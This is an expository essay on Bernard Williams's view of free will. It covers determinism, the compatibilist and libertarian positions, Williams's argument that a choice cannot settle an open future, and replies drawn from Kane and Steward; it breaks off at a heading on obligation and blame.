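# Bernard Williams on How Free the Will Needs to Be

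## What is the free-will problem, and what is Williams's answer in outline?

The free-will problem is the question of whether people can act freely, and be responsible for what they do, if the causes of their actions trace back to things beyond their control. Philosophers have mostly treated it as a problem about how human choice fits into the natural world. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) thought that most of the difficulty comes from what modern people expect of blame. In his view, people already have all the freedom, as agents, that an honest ethical life requires.

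Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport at six in the morning but doesn't turn up, and you miss your flight. If you learned that a lorry had hit her car on the way, you would stop blaming her. But in fact she woke, remembered the promise and decided to stay in bed, so you blame her. Your blame seems to rest on two thoughts: that she could have come, and that staying at home was her own doing.

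Now suppose someone fills in the history. The friend was short of sleep. She has always found it hard to do things she does not feel like doing, and she grew up in a house where nobody kept their word. A neuroscientist might add an account of her brain that morning. She chose very little of this, and the parts she did choose have histories of their own, which lead back to events before her birth. None of this is an ordinary excuse, like the lorry, but it can make the blame feel less secure. If her decision was the last link in a chain that began before she existed, in what sense could she have come? And how far was staying at home her doing? The same worry applies to everyone, because one could tell this kind of story about anyone who has broken or kept a promise.

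### Determinism and three responses to it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago and those laws left only one way for that morning to go.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. The first concerns alternatives. A person who acts of her own free will could have done something else, but under determinism the actual past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so nobody acts of her own free will. The second concerns where an act comes from. A person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of the act, which means that something necessary for it begins with her and that no earlier conditions were enough to bring that thing about. Under determinism, earlier conditions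 were always enough, and they existed long before the friend was born. The second argument does not depend on the first, because even if two futures had been open to the friend at six o'clock, someone might still doubt that she was the ultimate source of the one that came about.

There are three standard responses.

Compatibilism is the view that free will and moral responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist will say that the friend is to blame, since she knew what she had promised, nothing prevented her from coming, and she stayed in bed because she preferred to, whatever caused that preference. Compatibilists differ over which step of the arguments to reject. Some hold that she could have come even in a deterministic world. Older compatibilists of this kind, in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, took this to mean that she would have come if she had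 wanted to. Others hold that she can be responsible whether or not she could have done otherwise. Williams calls compatibilists "reconcilers" because they try to reconcile responsibility with determinism.

Libertarianism is the view that people have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. (It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name.) A libertarian will blame the friend too, but the libertarian's reason is that both courses were really open to her as she lay there, and she herself settled which one she took.

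Scepticism about responsibility is the view that nobody is morally responsible in the sense that would make blame or punishment deserved. A sceptic will say that the friend let you down, and perhaps that you should book a taxi next time, but that she does not deserve blame. Some sceptics argue from determinism. Others think she would not deserve blame even if determinism were false, because a little randomness in the brain would give her no more control over her decision than a fixed chain of causes would.

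Libertarians and the sceptics who argue from determinism therefore agree, against the compatibilists, that determinism and responsibility cannot both be real. Philosophers call this claim incompatibilism. Most of the modern literature on free will is a dispute over whether it is true.

### Williams and his texts

Williams read Greats at Oxford, a degree that runs from Homer and Virgil through the ancient historians to contemporary philosophy, and Greek literature remained important to him. One of his tutors was Richard Hare, who tried to derive the form of moral judgement from the logic of words like "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Hare's approach to philosophy always repelled him. Williams came to reject any attempt to codify ethics into a theory, whether utilitarian (judging acts by the welfare they produce) or Kantian (deriving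 moral duty from reason alone). He also did a good deal of public work, and chaired the British government's committee on obscenity and censorship, which reported in 1979. In 1987 he left for Berkeley in protest at what the Thatcher government's policies were doing to British universities, and in 1990 he returned to Oxford to take Hare's old chair.

Williams wrote no single book on free will. Paul Russell (2020), in *Free Will & the Tragic Predicament*, describes his contributions as scattered over nearly four decades and written in a style so compressed that it is sometimes unclear what he is committed to. Russell also finds it odd that Williams and the leading figures in the free-will debate mostly ignored one another, although the debate was flourishing and Williams was among the most influential moral philosophers of his time. Russell attributes this partly to Williams's growing impatience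 with analytic philosophy's neglect of history, and partly to his view that the participants were asking the wrong questions.

Three texts matter most. The shortest and most direct is *How Free Does the Will Need to Be?* (Williams, 1985), which Williams gave as the Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas on 27 March of that year. The university's philosophy department published it in 1986. The text is fourteen pages long, including notes, and Williams states his thesis about free will in the closing paragraph.

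Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the fullest statement of his views on ethics, was published the same year (1985). Its last chapter, "Morality, the Peculiar Institution", attacks what he calls morality, and its title borrows the American South's euphemism for slavery. Williams discusses free will only briefly in the book. He says that anything useful on what people can do, or could have done, would need a wide-ranging discussion that he will not attempt. But he hints in a note that causal explanation may bear differently on different parts of our thinking about action and responsibility. He takes up that idea in the Kansas lecture, where he refers the reader back to the book's last chapter for what "morality" means.

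The third text, *Shame and Necessity* (Williams 1993), came eight years later and grew out of lectures he gave at Berkeley in 1989. It examines Homer's and the Greek tragedians' ideas of action, responsibility and shame. Many scholars had seen progress from the Greeks' primitive versions of these ideas to mature modern ones. Williams thinks this view is wrong about the Greeks and, more importantly, about us. He argues that modern people rely, without admitting it, on much the same conceptions as the Greeks did, and he distinguishes what we think from "what we merely think that we think". Russell considers this book Williams's most detailed treatment of responsibility, though not a complete one. Several papers fill gaps in it, including "Moral Luck" (1976) and "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989).

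### "Ethical" and "moral"

Most people use "ethical" and "moral" interchangeably. Williams does not, and his view of free will is unintelligible without the difference.

Williams begins *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* with a question Plato ascribes to Socrates: how should one live? Anything that bears on how to live, and on how to treat other people, may count as an ethical consideration. Williams declines to define "ethical" more sharply and says its vagueness does no harm. He uses "moral" more narrowly. The two words began as near equivalents, each related to a word for custom or disposition, though the Latin source of "moral" leaned towards social expectation and the Greek source of "ethical" towards individual character. He thinks "morality" has since come to mean one particular development of the ethical, which he calls the morality system. It is dominant in the modern West and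 organised around obligation, blame and voluntary action.

Ethical thought about the broken promise can consider whether your friend cares about you, whether she is reliable, how she feels about it now, how she might make it up to you, and whether you have treated her any better. It can also consider her obligation, since Williams accepts the everyday idea that a promise creates one. Within the morality system, by contrast, the questions narrow to whether she was under an obligation and whether she broke it voluntarily. If so, she is to blame, and on this view blame is the response that matters. Much then depends on what "voluntarily" means, and anyone who examines that closely will soon be asking whether her will was free.

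Williams describes the morality system as "the outlook, or, incoherently, part of the outlook, of almost all of us". Kant, in Williams's view, gave the purest account of it, but he did not invent it. Williams does not reject ethics as a whole. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, reads him as rejecting morality from the standpoint of the ethical, and as denying that morality is simply ethical life in a purified and more rational form.

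In *Shame and Necessity*, Williams uses the same distinction to criticize other writers. Scholars who tell a story of progress since the Greeks often say that the Greeks lacked a *moral* notion of responsibility. Williams observes that these scholars very often italicize "moral", and he suspects they are worried, with good reason, about whether the word can do what they want it to. He believes that when modern people try to say exactly what the Greeks were missing, they find that they have no clear idea.

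### The thesis

Williams thinks the usual debate confuses two questions. The first is whether choice, decision and intentional action can exist in a world where science could in principle explain all of them. The second is whether choice and action of that kind are enough for responsibility and blame. Williams answers yes to the first question, without reservation. The friend really did decide to stay in bed, and no discovery about her brain will show otherwise.

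His answer to the second question is "no, not as it stands". He adds that the question often has no definite answer, because it is unclear how far our ethical ideas are tied to the hopes and confusions of morality. He says those ideas would need revising even if nobody had ever worried about determinism, because they conflict with what people already know about their own psychology. Once we have brought them closer to the truth, he thinks, they will be consistent with scientific explanations of what people choose and do.

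Williams then gives the lecture's best-known sentence, "The will is as free as it needs to be." He immediately rules out two ways of taking this as reassurance.

Libertarians would take it to mean that the will can meet every demand the morality system makes. If so, the friend's decision ultimately did not depend on her character or upbringing, and she alone is to blame. Williams does not believe anyone has such a will.

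Williams expects reconcilers to read the sentence the other way, as saying that the will is free enough to keep the morality system "in adequate business". They would grant that the friend has no extraordinary power over her own decisions but blame her exactly as before, confident that ordinary powers are enough. Williams rejects this reading too. He agrees with the reconcilers that she chose, but denies that the inquiry leaves the practice of blame unchanged. There is some dispute about whether he is still a compatibilist.

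He means that we have enough freedom to lead "a significant ethical life in truthful understanding of what that life involves". Williams opens the Kansas lecture by observing that the freedom at issue in the classical problem, if it exists, does not come in degrees. How free the will *needs* to be therefore depends on what the freedom is for, and Williams answers that it is for living ethically without deceiving ourselves. In *Recasting Responsibility*, Russell accordingly sees him as trying to show that the illusions of morality generate the free-will problem, rather than as offering another solution to it. Someone convinced that blame is empty unless the friend was the ultimate source of her act will find little comfort here, because Williams does not supply that kind of freedom and thinks we should stop asking for it.

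Williams notes in passing that the thesis covers "merely our freedom as agents", and not our political or social freedom, which he calls the more important question. Political and social freedom plainly does come in degrees. A friend who lives under a curfew, or who will be dismissed if she is late for work, has less of it than one who can come and go as she likes, though both can decide whether to keep a promise. The fact that people have all the freedom they need as agents is therefore no evidence that they have enough political or social freedom.

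## Why does Williams say determinism is not the problem?

Older compatibilists had a quick answer to determinism. They held that freedom is the opposite of constraint, not of causal necessity. On this view, a man with a gun at his head is not free. Your friend's decision to stay in bed had causes, as everything does if determinism is true, but she acted freely because nobody forced her.

Williams thinks the older compatibilists were wrong to focus on freedom from constraint. He starts from what he reports as John Locke's view, that we should ask whether we have a will, not whether the will is free. Freedom from constraint comes in degrees, since a gunman can rule out a few of your options or nearly all of them, but having a will does not. So the older compatibilists may have solved a different problem. Williams treats this mismatch only as grounds for suspicion and goes on to examine how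 threats affect a choice.

### The highwayman and the sailors

In the usual examples, somebody deliberately uses threats or force so that a person can no longer get what he originally wanted, or can get it only by giving up more. When a highwayman says "Your money or your life", Williams points out that the traveller will lose his money either way, and can choose only whether to lose his life as well. A captive who knows a valuable secret may be better placed. If his captors threaten to kill him, he can frustrate them by dying with the secret, and so get part of what he wanted.

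Both men still choose. Williams compares them with sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm to save themselves and the ship, an example Aristotle gives in the *Nicomachean Ethics* when discussing actions done through fear of greater evils. Nobody is threatening the sailors, but like the traveller, they settle for less because their original aim would now require too great a sacrifice. We also hold them responsible for their decision, so we might compliment them on their prudence or tell them off for panicking. Neither response would make sense if they had not decided anything.

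The storm changes which actions are reasonable. Throwing a merchant's goods into the sea would be outrageous on a calm day, but in a storm it may be the best thing to do. This gives the sailors an excuse for losing the cargo without implying that they lost their power to choose. Similarly, if a robber stopped your friend on her way to you and demanded her car, you would not blame her for failing to arrive. You might say she was right not to argue, but you would still be judging a decision she made. A court can also excuse someone for acting under a threat without supposing that he made no choice.

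Williams thinks the phrase "against their will" means less than it seems to when applied to such people. In the storm, given the alternative, the sailors do want to throw the cargo overboard, though they did not want to lose it when they left port and would not want to in ordinary weather.

Once the sailors and the traveller count as choosing, it is hard to see why constraint should matter to free will at all. Everyone chooses from a limited set of options, each with drawbacks. Your friend could get up tired or break her promise, but she could not sleep until nine and also be at your door at six. If such limits made a choice unfree, nobody would ever choose freely. Threats and storms suddenly reduce a person's options, and constraint differs only in that another person has reduced them on purpose. This doesn't affect whether the victim decided, so Williams calls constraint "a red herring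 so far as freewill is concerned".

The argument works for threats but not for physical force, because a traveller whom robbers carry off has not acted at all. It shows that compatibilists cannot establish their view by pointing out that most people, most of the time, are not acting under threat, but this does not refute compatibilism.

Williams explains why people find constraint specially opposed to freedom. One reason is that a storm frustrates sailors, but a robber's victim also has someone to resent. Another is that the victim's act serves the robber's purposes. People who conclude that they *must* do something are usually expressing a concern central to their lives, like a father who concludes that he must go back into a burning house for his child. The traveller may also conclude that he must hand over his purse, but his deepest concerns are involved only as things to protect, and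 the plan he carries out may have nothing to do with anything he cares about. Yet some of our most serious and responsible decisions also take the form "I must", and Williams regards the fact that people reach such conclusions under threat as further evidence that constraint has nothing to do with free will.

### Two problems instead of one

Compatibilists usually describe their task as reconciling two things, determinism and moral responsibility. Williams thinks they leave out a third, psychological ideas such as choice, decision and rational action. If you know that your friend decided to stay in bed, you know something about her mind, but not yet whether she was to blame. So there are three sets of items to relate to one another, and two problems about how they fit.

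| Problem | What seems to be at risk | What seems to threaten it | Williams's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| About action | Psychological items: choice, decision, intention, trying | Determinism, or a full scientific explanation of thought and action | No conflict |
| About ethics | Ethical items: responsibility, blame | The possibility that choice of a scientifically explicable kind is not enough for them | Not reconciled as they stand, and often no definite answer |

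The miscount leads people to talk past one another. A compatibilist argues that your friend really did decide, even if science could explain her decision completely, and assumes that determinism therefore doesn't threaten blame. An opponent replies that blame requires something more than deciding, which determinism rules out. Further study of her brain won't settle their dispute, because they may already agree on everything it could show.

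Williams also thinks both sides tend to assume they understand responsibility and blame at least as well as they understand choice. Incompatibilists sometimes accuse compatibilists of changing the subject by replacing our actual idea of moral responsibility with a weaker one that determinism doesn't threaten. This accusation makes sense only if we have a definite idea to begin with. Williams doubts that we do, and his doubts don't come mainly from science. He says compatibilists have failed to the extent that they based their case on "moral responsibility".

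### Full explanation without determinism

Williams considers it established beyond reasonable doubt that the free-will problem is not about determinism. He says that belief in a deterministic universe may once have been the best reason to expect science to explain states of mind and actions, but that it is now much easier to believe in such explanations than in determinism. He calls them "strong naturalistic explanations" and thinks their mere possibility creates the problem. In a later piece that Russell quotes, Williams calls determinism "obscure and over-ambitious" and says the real issue is how freedom relates to the strongest psychophysical science we can imagine.

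If physicists proved that some events in atoms are random, a neuroscientist's account of your friend's morning could still be as thorough as before, and anyone who had felt uneasy about blaming her would probably still feel uneasy.

An incompatibilist may answer that only strict laws raise the difficulty, because only they imply that your friend *had* to stay in bed. Williams doubts this. He borrows a point from Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) that a strict law could apply only to an exact microscopic state that might recur, and we have almost no chance of ever establishing a claim at that level. If the claim failed merely because of some randomness, that would be uninteresting. Looser explanations could also disturb our ethical ideas just as much, if any explanation could. If a neuroscientist could predict the night before whether your friend would get up, and was right 95 times in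 a hundred, the five failures would do little to restore your confidence in blaming her.

Williams admits that the phrase "strong naturalistic explanation" is extremely vague, but he does not think the vagueness matters here. He proposes to test our ideas against the strongest such explanations we could entertain. If the idea of choice survives that test, we do not need to know which weaker explanation is true.

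Williams replaces determinism with looser explanations, but this does not answer the argument about alternatives, which Peter van Inwagen developed into the consequence argument, because that argument requires strict determinism. The worry about where an act comes from depends much less on determinism. If your friend's upbringing and the state of her brain explain why she stayed in bed, it is tempting to say that the source of the act lies outside her, whether or not strict laws are involved.

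### O'Shaughnessy on trying

Williams is just as confident that our psychological ideas can survive the test. He says that choice, reasoned choice and decision, action, intentional action, reasoned intentional action, and trying are all compatible with "any conceivable possibility of naturalistic explanation". He cites Brian O'Shaughnessy's *The Will* (1980) and unnamed others for support, but does not say what O'Shaughnessy's argument is. The book fills two volumes and centres on a theory of trying.

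O'Shaughnessy holds that whenever people act intentionally, they try to do something. It sounds odd to say that you tried to sign your name when you signed it without difficulty, but an odd remark can still be true, as Timothy Cleveland explains in *Trying and Mental Causation*. If you have eaten a whole pizza, it would be misleading but true to say that you ate half a pizza. In an early paper, which Kirk Ludwig quotes in *Let me go and try*, O'Shaughnessy says that trying to do something consists in intentionally doing, for that purpose, whatever you think it will take, assuming that the rest of the world co-operates.

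A person can try to do something and fail. If a man does not know that his arm has become paralysed, he may try to raise it when a doctor asks him to, and be astonished to see it lying still. No muscle has contracted, and at most there has been some activity in his brain, but he will insist that he tried. O'Shaughnessy concludes that trying is a real psychological event. He also distinguishes it from intending, since a person can intend to do something without yet trying to do it.

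Traditional believers in acts of will would say that trying to raise one's arm is a purely inner event, which then causes the arm to rise. O'Shaughnessy thinks this turns the link between mind and body into magic. In his own theory, trying is a single event with a psychological and a physical aspect. David Pears explains in *The Will and the Body* that this event must be both what the man is directly aware of as trying to raise his arm and, in its physical aspect, what causes his arm to rise. It begins in the brain and, if all goes well, spreads through the nerves and muscles. When the attempt succeeds, O'Shaughnessy says, the trying and the action are the same event.

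If he is right, a complete account of how nerves and muscles produced a movement is compatible with the person having produced it. The clearest statement of this is a passage quoted in H. D. Lewis's *O'Shaughnessy on Mind and Body* (1982), an admiring but unconvinced review. O'Shaughnessy grants that his arm rose because a muscle contracted, but denies that this makes the muscle the source of the movement "in opposition to me". He writes that agent and mechanism cannot be "mutually competing causal forces", because "a mechanism's effecting something is an agent's effecting something". People need such a mechanism to act. Pears agrees that a creature without suitable links between its brain and its limbs could not control its body, and so could not even try to. A neuroscientist who traced the whole route from your friend's brain to the hand that switched off her alarm would have described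 how she switched it off, and given no reason to think that she didn't.

This is good support for what Williams says about trying and bodily action, and it does not depend on the most disputed parts of O'Shaughnessy's theory. Pears doubts that a successful attempt is identical with the action, and suggests that trying may be only the first part of it. Cleveland sees no need for a special event of willing, since a runner who tries to reach second base is simply running there. Ludwig denies that there is any such thing as trying. On his view, when we say that someone tried to open a door, we mean only that she did something with the intention of opening it. But none of these rival views makes trying depend on a gap in the physical explanation of what we do. Cleveland argues that when we explain an action by the person's intention, we interpret her behaviour as aimed at a goal, and that this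 does not compete with an explanation of its physical causes.

Williams also needs his claim to hold for choice and decision, but O'Shaughnessy's view supports him less well here. O'Shaughnessy separates relatively primitive events, such as sensations and strivings, from thoughts, beliefs and intentions, which he calls properly mental. In the second edition of *The Will*, he holds that laws linking mind and body govern bodily actions but do not apply to what is properly mental. He says we stand "within and without physical nature", and he describes a man making a chair. Physics can explain how each piece of wood moved into place, but O'Shaughnessy thinks we would look in vain for a similar explanation of why the pieces came together in a form that fits the human body.

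Williams needs the idea of choice to survive even the strictest scientific explanation. O'Shaughnessy seems to hold that thoughts and intentions will never have such an explanation. If that is right, the idea of choice will never have to survive one, but this doesn't show that it could.

The causal theory of intentional action, which Donald Davidson pioneered, can help fill this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls it the most widely accepted theory and gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Davidson argues that the haircut, and not the soda, is Larry's actual reason for going because his desire for a haircut caused him to go. On this theory an action must have the right sort of causes to be intentional, so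 discovering that it has causes doesn't show that it was unintentional. Much the same is true of deciding. Your friend weighed her promise against her tiredness and decided to stay in bed, and anyone explaining how her brain did the weighing would be assuming that some weighing took place.

The idea of choice can survive any explanation of how choosing works, but perhaps not the discovery that our intentions have no causal effect on what we do. Some people have drawn that conclusion from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most experts now think it rests on conceptual and empirical mistakes. If it had been right, your friend's decision would have had nothing to do with her staying in bed. So Williams claims slightly too much when he says "any conceivable possibility" of explanation.

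### Does this beg the question?

An incompatibilist could accept all this and still object that Williams has assumed what he needed to prove. She would grant that choice is compatible with science if "choice" means only a psychological process of weighing options and settling on one. But she thinks responsibility requires *real* choice, in which more than one course is open until the person chooses, and that we can't find out whether anyone has that by studying the psychological process. Lewis makes a similar complaint against O'Shaughnessy, who he says seems to leave no room for the "genuinely open choice" that philosophers such as C. D. Broad and C. A. Campbell considered essential to moral accountability. For Lewis, such choices arise when a person's inclinations conflict with what seems to be her duty, as your friend's did at six in the morning.

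Williams raises the complaint himself and concedes part of it. He says that if our ethical ideas did need a metaphysical notion of choice, reconciling a purely psychological notion with science would not be much progress. But we can describe what your friend did, and understand why she did it, without a metaphysical notion. We seem to need one only when we ask whether she deserves blame. So in his distinction between the two problems, the complaint belongs to the one about ethics, and it gives us no reason to doubt that she made a choice in the psychological sense.

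That reply is incomplete. Whichever of the two problems the incompatibilist has raised, she still wants to know whether anyone has real choice, and whether responsibility is possible without it. Williams answers that the metaphysical notion of choice would be useless even to the people who want it, because the idea that a choice settles an open future does not make sense of how choosing, intending and acting are related.

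## Would we be freer if our choices settled an open future?

On Monday Anna chooses to resign from her job on Friday. It is natural to think that whether she would resign was open until she chose, and that her choice settled it. Williams thinks this idea lies behind the demand for a metaphysical notion of choice. In the third section of the Kansas lecture, he tries to show that the idea, which he attributes to no one in particular, is "hopeless".

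Williams sets out this idea with a model in which time branches forward. An event is possible at a given moment if it lies on at least one later branch, and necessary if it lies on all of them. On Monday morning there are branches on which Anna resigns on Friday and branches on which she stays. If she really chooses to resign, her choice determines for the first time that she will, so it must close the branches on which she stays. Nobody could therefore really choose something that already lay on every branch. If determinism is true, there is only ever one branch, so nobody really chooses anything.

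Williams says his objection doesn't come from a prejudice in favour of determinism or of economical theories. He asks what exactly Anna's choice determines.

### The argument step by step

1. A real choice closes branches. Whatever Anna's choice determines must lie on every branch from then on, and must not have done so before.
2. Suppose Monday's choice determines that she resigns on Friday. Then from Monday onwards there is no branch on which she stays, and she can't change her mind on Wednesday, whatever her employer offers her. Williams calls this absurd. Nobody could want a notion of choice that made every choice irrevocable.
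3. Suppose instead that the branches close only on Friday, when she hands in her letter. Then the theory is about acting, or at most about choices that coincide with acting. What Anna did on Monday was not a real choice, only a "harbinger" of something later. Yet the experience of choosing in advance is part of what makes the picture attractive.
4. So Monday's choice must determine something nearer to hand. It puts Anna into a state that will, other things being equal, issue in her resigning on Friday.
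5. Not every such state will do. Anna might take a drug on Monday that will make her hand in the letter on Friday in a trance. To distinguish an intention from the effects of the drug, it seems we must add that she can still change her mind, and that "issuing in" her resignation is not simply the same as causing it.
6. But if she can still change her mind, there are still branches on which she stays, and it is still up to her whether one of them comes about. How, Williams asks, has her choice shut off any possibilities?
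7. Either her intention causes her to resign, perhaps in some special way, or it does not. If it does, then a state of Anna can cause her to resign while she still has the power not to, and anyone who admits this has less reason to want the picture. If it does not, she still has everything to do on Friday, and Monday's choice is a harbinger again.
8. The picture therefore makes no sense of how choosing in advance, intending and acting are related.

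A defender might answer the seventh step by pointing out that Anna put herself into the state that causes her to resign. Williams replies that this comes at the wrong point in the argument, because the defender has already admitted that Anna can still refrain on Friday while the cause is at work. How the cause arose doesn't weaken that admission.

### Closing some branches and not others

The second step seems right. Randolph Clarke makes a similar point in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, a paper on a different theory. If he firmly decides whether to attend a conference next year, he says, he has settled the question, although new information could reopen it. He seems to have settled whether he will attend, and not only what he intends, because if someone then tried to change his mind, he could reply that the matter was already settled. So Anna doesn't have to close every branch on which she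 stays in order to settle on Monday, in this sense, that she will resign.

The sixth step is hasty, however. On Monday morning there were branches on which Anna went to bed still undecided, and her choice closed them. A defender can coherently say that on Monday she settled what she then intended, and on Friday she settled whether she resigned.

Her choice may also close some of the branches that lead to her staying. Before she chose, there were branches on which she never thought about the matter again and stayed in her job. Suppose that after her choice, she resigns on every remaining branch unless she reconsiders or something prevents her. She has then ruled out staying by default but can still change her mind, which is roughly what people want from a decision.

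Alternatively, her choice might only make it more likely that she will resign, perhaps raising the chance from 50 to 95 per cent. Robert Kane, the best-known recent defender of libertarianism, points out that causes need not make their effects inevitable. In *Free Will*, he describes the assumption that an undetermined event has no cause as one of the oldest mistakes in the subject. His point greatly weakens the seventh step. Libertarians object only to causes that leave a single branch, so they can agree that Anna's intention causes her to resign while leaving her able not to, provided that the intention did not guarantee it.

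Both proposals escape the dilemma, but in both, the extra branches do nothing to explain how Anna's choice on Monday bears on what she does on Friday. The drug might also raise the chance of her resigning to 95 per cent, so a rise in probability can't be what makes her state an intention. That must have more to do with her reasons and her ability to reconsider them. A compatibilist can describe Anna in almost the same way. In a deterministic world, too, she will resign unless she reconsiders or something prevents her, and a colleague who hears of her decision has good reason to start looking for a replacement.

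The libertarian will reply that in a deterministic world Anna could not really have reconsidered unless she was always going to. That may be right, but it is the older argument about alternatives, and nothing in Williams's eight steps answers it. It also doesn't help the libertarian that Friday *looks* open to Anna while she is making up her mind, because she could regard it as open even if only one future were possible. Soteriou's *Determining the Future* explores the connections between deliberating and regarding the future as open.

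### Kane's torn decisions

Kane's own theory gives Williams even less to attack, because Kane agrees that most free actions do not have to be undetermined. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) says that only what he calls self-forming actions must be undetermined. Through these actions, people shape the character and motives they later act from. They occur when someone is torn between two courses and has strong reasons for each.

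Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She is torn between stopping to get help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. He suggests that each set of motives has its own network of neurons in her brain, and that each network creates noise that hinders the other. The noise is sensitive to tiny undetermined events in individual neurons. She chooses when one of the networks reaches a threshold despite the interference. Until then the outcome is open, but she will have her own reasons for whichever choice she makes.

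The businesswoman has to decide what to do now rather than plan for Friday, and her decision settles which of her motives will prevail. If Anna is similarly torn on Monday between her conscience and her mortgage, Kane can say that she settles the same kind of thing. He need not say that she also settles what she will do on Friday. She may waver again, or by Friday her will may be so firmly set that she can't do otherwise, which he thinks may have been true of Martin Luther when he broke with Rome. Kane allows for choices with irrevocable results, but he doesn't claim that every real choice is irrevocable, so Williams's second step doesn't apply to his view.

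*Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that Kane can't distinguish the two kinds of action, because his view of the brain implies that all choices are undetermined. If so, he can't use Luther as an example of a free but determined action, but he can still answer Williams, since Anna's resignation can be as undetermined as her choice.

It is harder to say whether this openness would make Anna freer. Palmer (2025), reviewing Kane's *The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*, states the familiar worry that an undetermined action would be a matter of chance. Kane himself describes Jane, who deliberates about her holiday and comes to prefer Hawaii to Colorado. If exactly the same deliberation could have led her to choose Colorado, that choice would look like a fluke, and she might well suspect that something was wrong with her brain.

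Kane replies that chance need not remove responsibility. If a man in a rage swings his arm at a glass table, a random event in his nerves may keep him from breaking it, but if it breaks, he can hardly blame chance. Three assassins with a 50, 80 and 100 per cent chance of hitting their target are equally guilty if they succeed. Kane concedes that the first two have less control than the third, but denies that they are less responsible.

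These examples are convincing, but the assassins had already decided whom to kill, and chance affected only whether they succeeded. In a torn decision, chance affects which aim the person ends up with. Kane recognises this difference and answers that the businesswoman is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. People are not aware of making two such efforts, and Kane offers this idea as a theory of what may be happening in the brain. He also says that the brain may well not contain the right sort of indeterminism, and that this is a question for science.

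If Kane is right about all of this, Anna resigns but might have stayed after the same thoughts and efforts, and nothing about her up to that moment explains the difference. Kane accepts that such choices are to some extent arbitrary. He compares her to a novelist whose heroine's character, as written so far, allows more than one next step. On his theory, Anna's past leaves open what sort of person she will become. Some people care a great deal about that openness, but it does not give her more control over the sort of person she becomes.

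### Steward on settling matters by acting

Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) takes the option that Williams rejects in his third step. She holds that agents, including animals, settle matters when they act. According to Philosophy Now, she thinks libertarians have concentrated too much on deciding and choosing, and one of her examples is Portia, a jumping spider that hunts deviously. She could therefore agree with Williams if he objected that her view was no longer a doctrine about choice.

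For Steward, a question is open if it could still go either way, and someone settles it at the moment one of the answers becomes impossible. Each question can be settled only once. If determinism is true, the distant past has already settled everything, so agents have nothing left to settle and there are therefore no agents. Since there plainly are agents, she concludes that determinism is false.

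This theory also covers Anna's choice on Monday, because making a decision is itself an action. She settles on Monday whether she decides then, and on Friday whether she resigns. But if she has excellent reasons to resign, made up her mind on Monday and has seen no cause to reconsider, how much is left for her to settle on Friday?

Steward (2013), in *Responses*, discusses a more extreme case from Michael Garnett. A madman called Crazy Singer will kill your family unless you press a button at exactly the right moment. It seems implausible that your freedom could depend on some chance that you will freeze with terror and fail to press it. Steward had thought that you might settle only the details, such as the precise movement of your finger, but she begins to doubt this when she imagines Singer dictating every detail as well. She suggests instead that what matters is the possibility of failure,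 which you guard against through care and concentration.

Most of life is not like this. In another of her 2013 *Responses*, Steward says that our reasons very rarely require a single course of action, and that we mostly settle what we do, not just when or how. She has reasons, she says, to finish what she is writing, to go for a swim and to give up philosophy altogether. But people often make decisions in order to stop weighing such reasons. The more Anna's decision on Monday fixes what she will do, the less she has to settle on Friday. If it fixes very little, it begins to look like the harbinger Williams complained of. This is a tension in Steward's view, not a contradiction, because she can say that Monday's decision leaves Anna less to settle, though never nothing. Anna may still have to hold her nerve outside her manager's door, but it is hard to see why the possibility of losing it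 would make her freer.

The difficulty gets worse if the future is as open as some of Steward's admirers would like. Steward calls the future open if more than one future is physically possible. Cohen (2023), in *Freedom and the Open Future*, objects that one of those futures might already be the actual one, in which case the question whether Anna resigns had an answer millions of years ago. Cohen concludes that there must be no actual future, and that any statement about what someone will freely do is false until they do it. So if Anna tells her sister on Monday evening that she will resign on Friday, and it is still up to her whether she does, what she says is false even if she later resigns. This is a strange conclusion for anyone who began by thinking that Monday's choice settled something.

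Steward disagrees with Williams more deeply about whether action itself is compatible with determinism. She argues that if a successful attempt simply is an action, as O'Shaughnessy held, whatever prevents earlier events from determining our actions also prevents them from determining our attempts. The branching argument doesn't help Williams here, because it concerns choices made in advance.

Her critics do better. Clarke grants that people settle things when they act, but doubts that they do so in her sense. When he makes up his mind whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy, he settles at that moment what he believes, even if the state of the world long ago guaranteed that he would believe it. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, admits that her appeal to the time of settling does not exclude this weaker sense. She relies instead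 on evidence, partly from developmental psychology, that the stronger sense is part of the concept of an agent that we all acquire as children. Eagle, in *AJP Book Note*, finds no such commitment in his own concept. He adds that if physicists discovered deterministic laws governing every particle in animals' bodies, we would still describe people and animals as agents. That seems right, since nobody who read about the discovery would conclude that Anna had not handed in her letter.

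Williams's argument succeeds against the picture he describes, in which choosing to do something later closes off every alternative to doing it. It also shows that we can understand how plans lead to actions without supposing that the future branches. But "hopeless" is too strong for libertarian theories in general, because Kane and Steward can each say, without contradiction, what a person settles and when.

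## Why does modern morality ask for so much freedom?

If an open future would not give Anna more control over her life, it is puzzling that so many people feel they need one. Williams thinks they feel this need only when they ask who deserves blame. In a note to *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he suggests that deliberation requires only "can", while blame requires "could have". Anna needs to know what she can do while she is making up her mind, but anyone who blames her afterwards has to think that she could have done something else, and it is much less clear what that means. The last chapter of the book explains how blame came to require so much.

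### Obligation and blame

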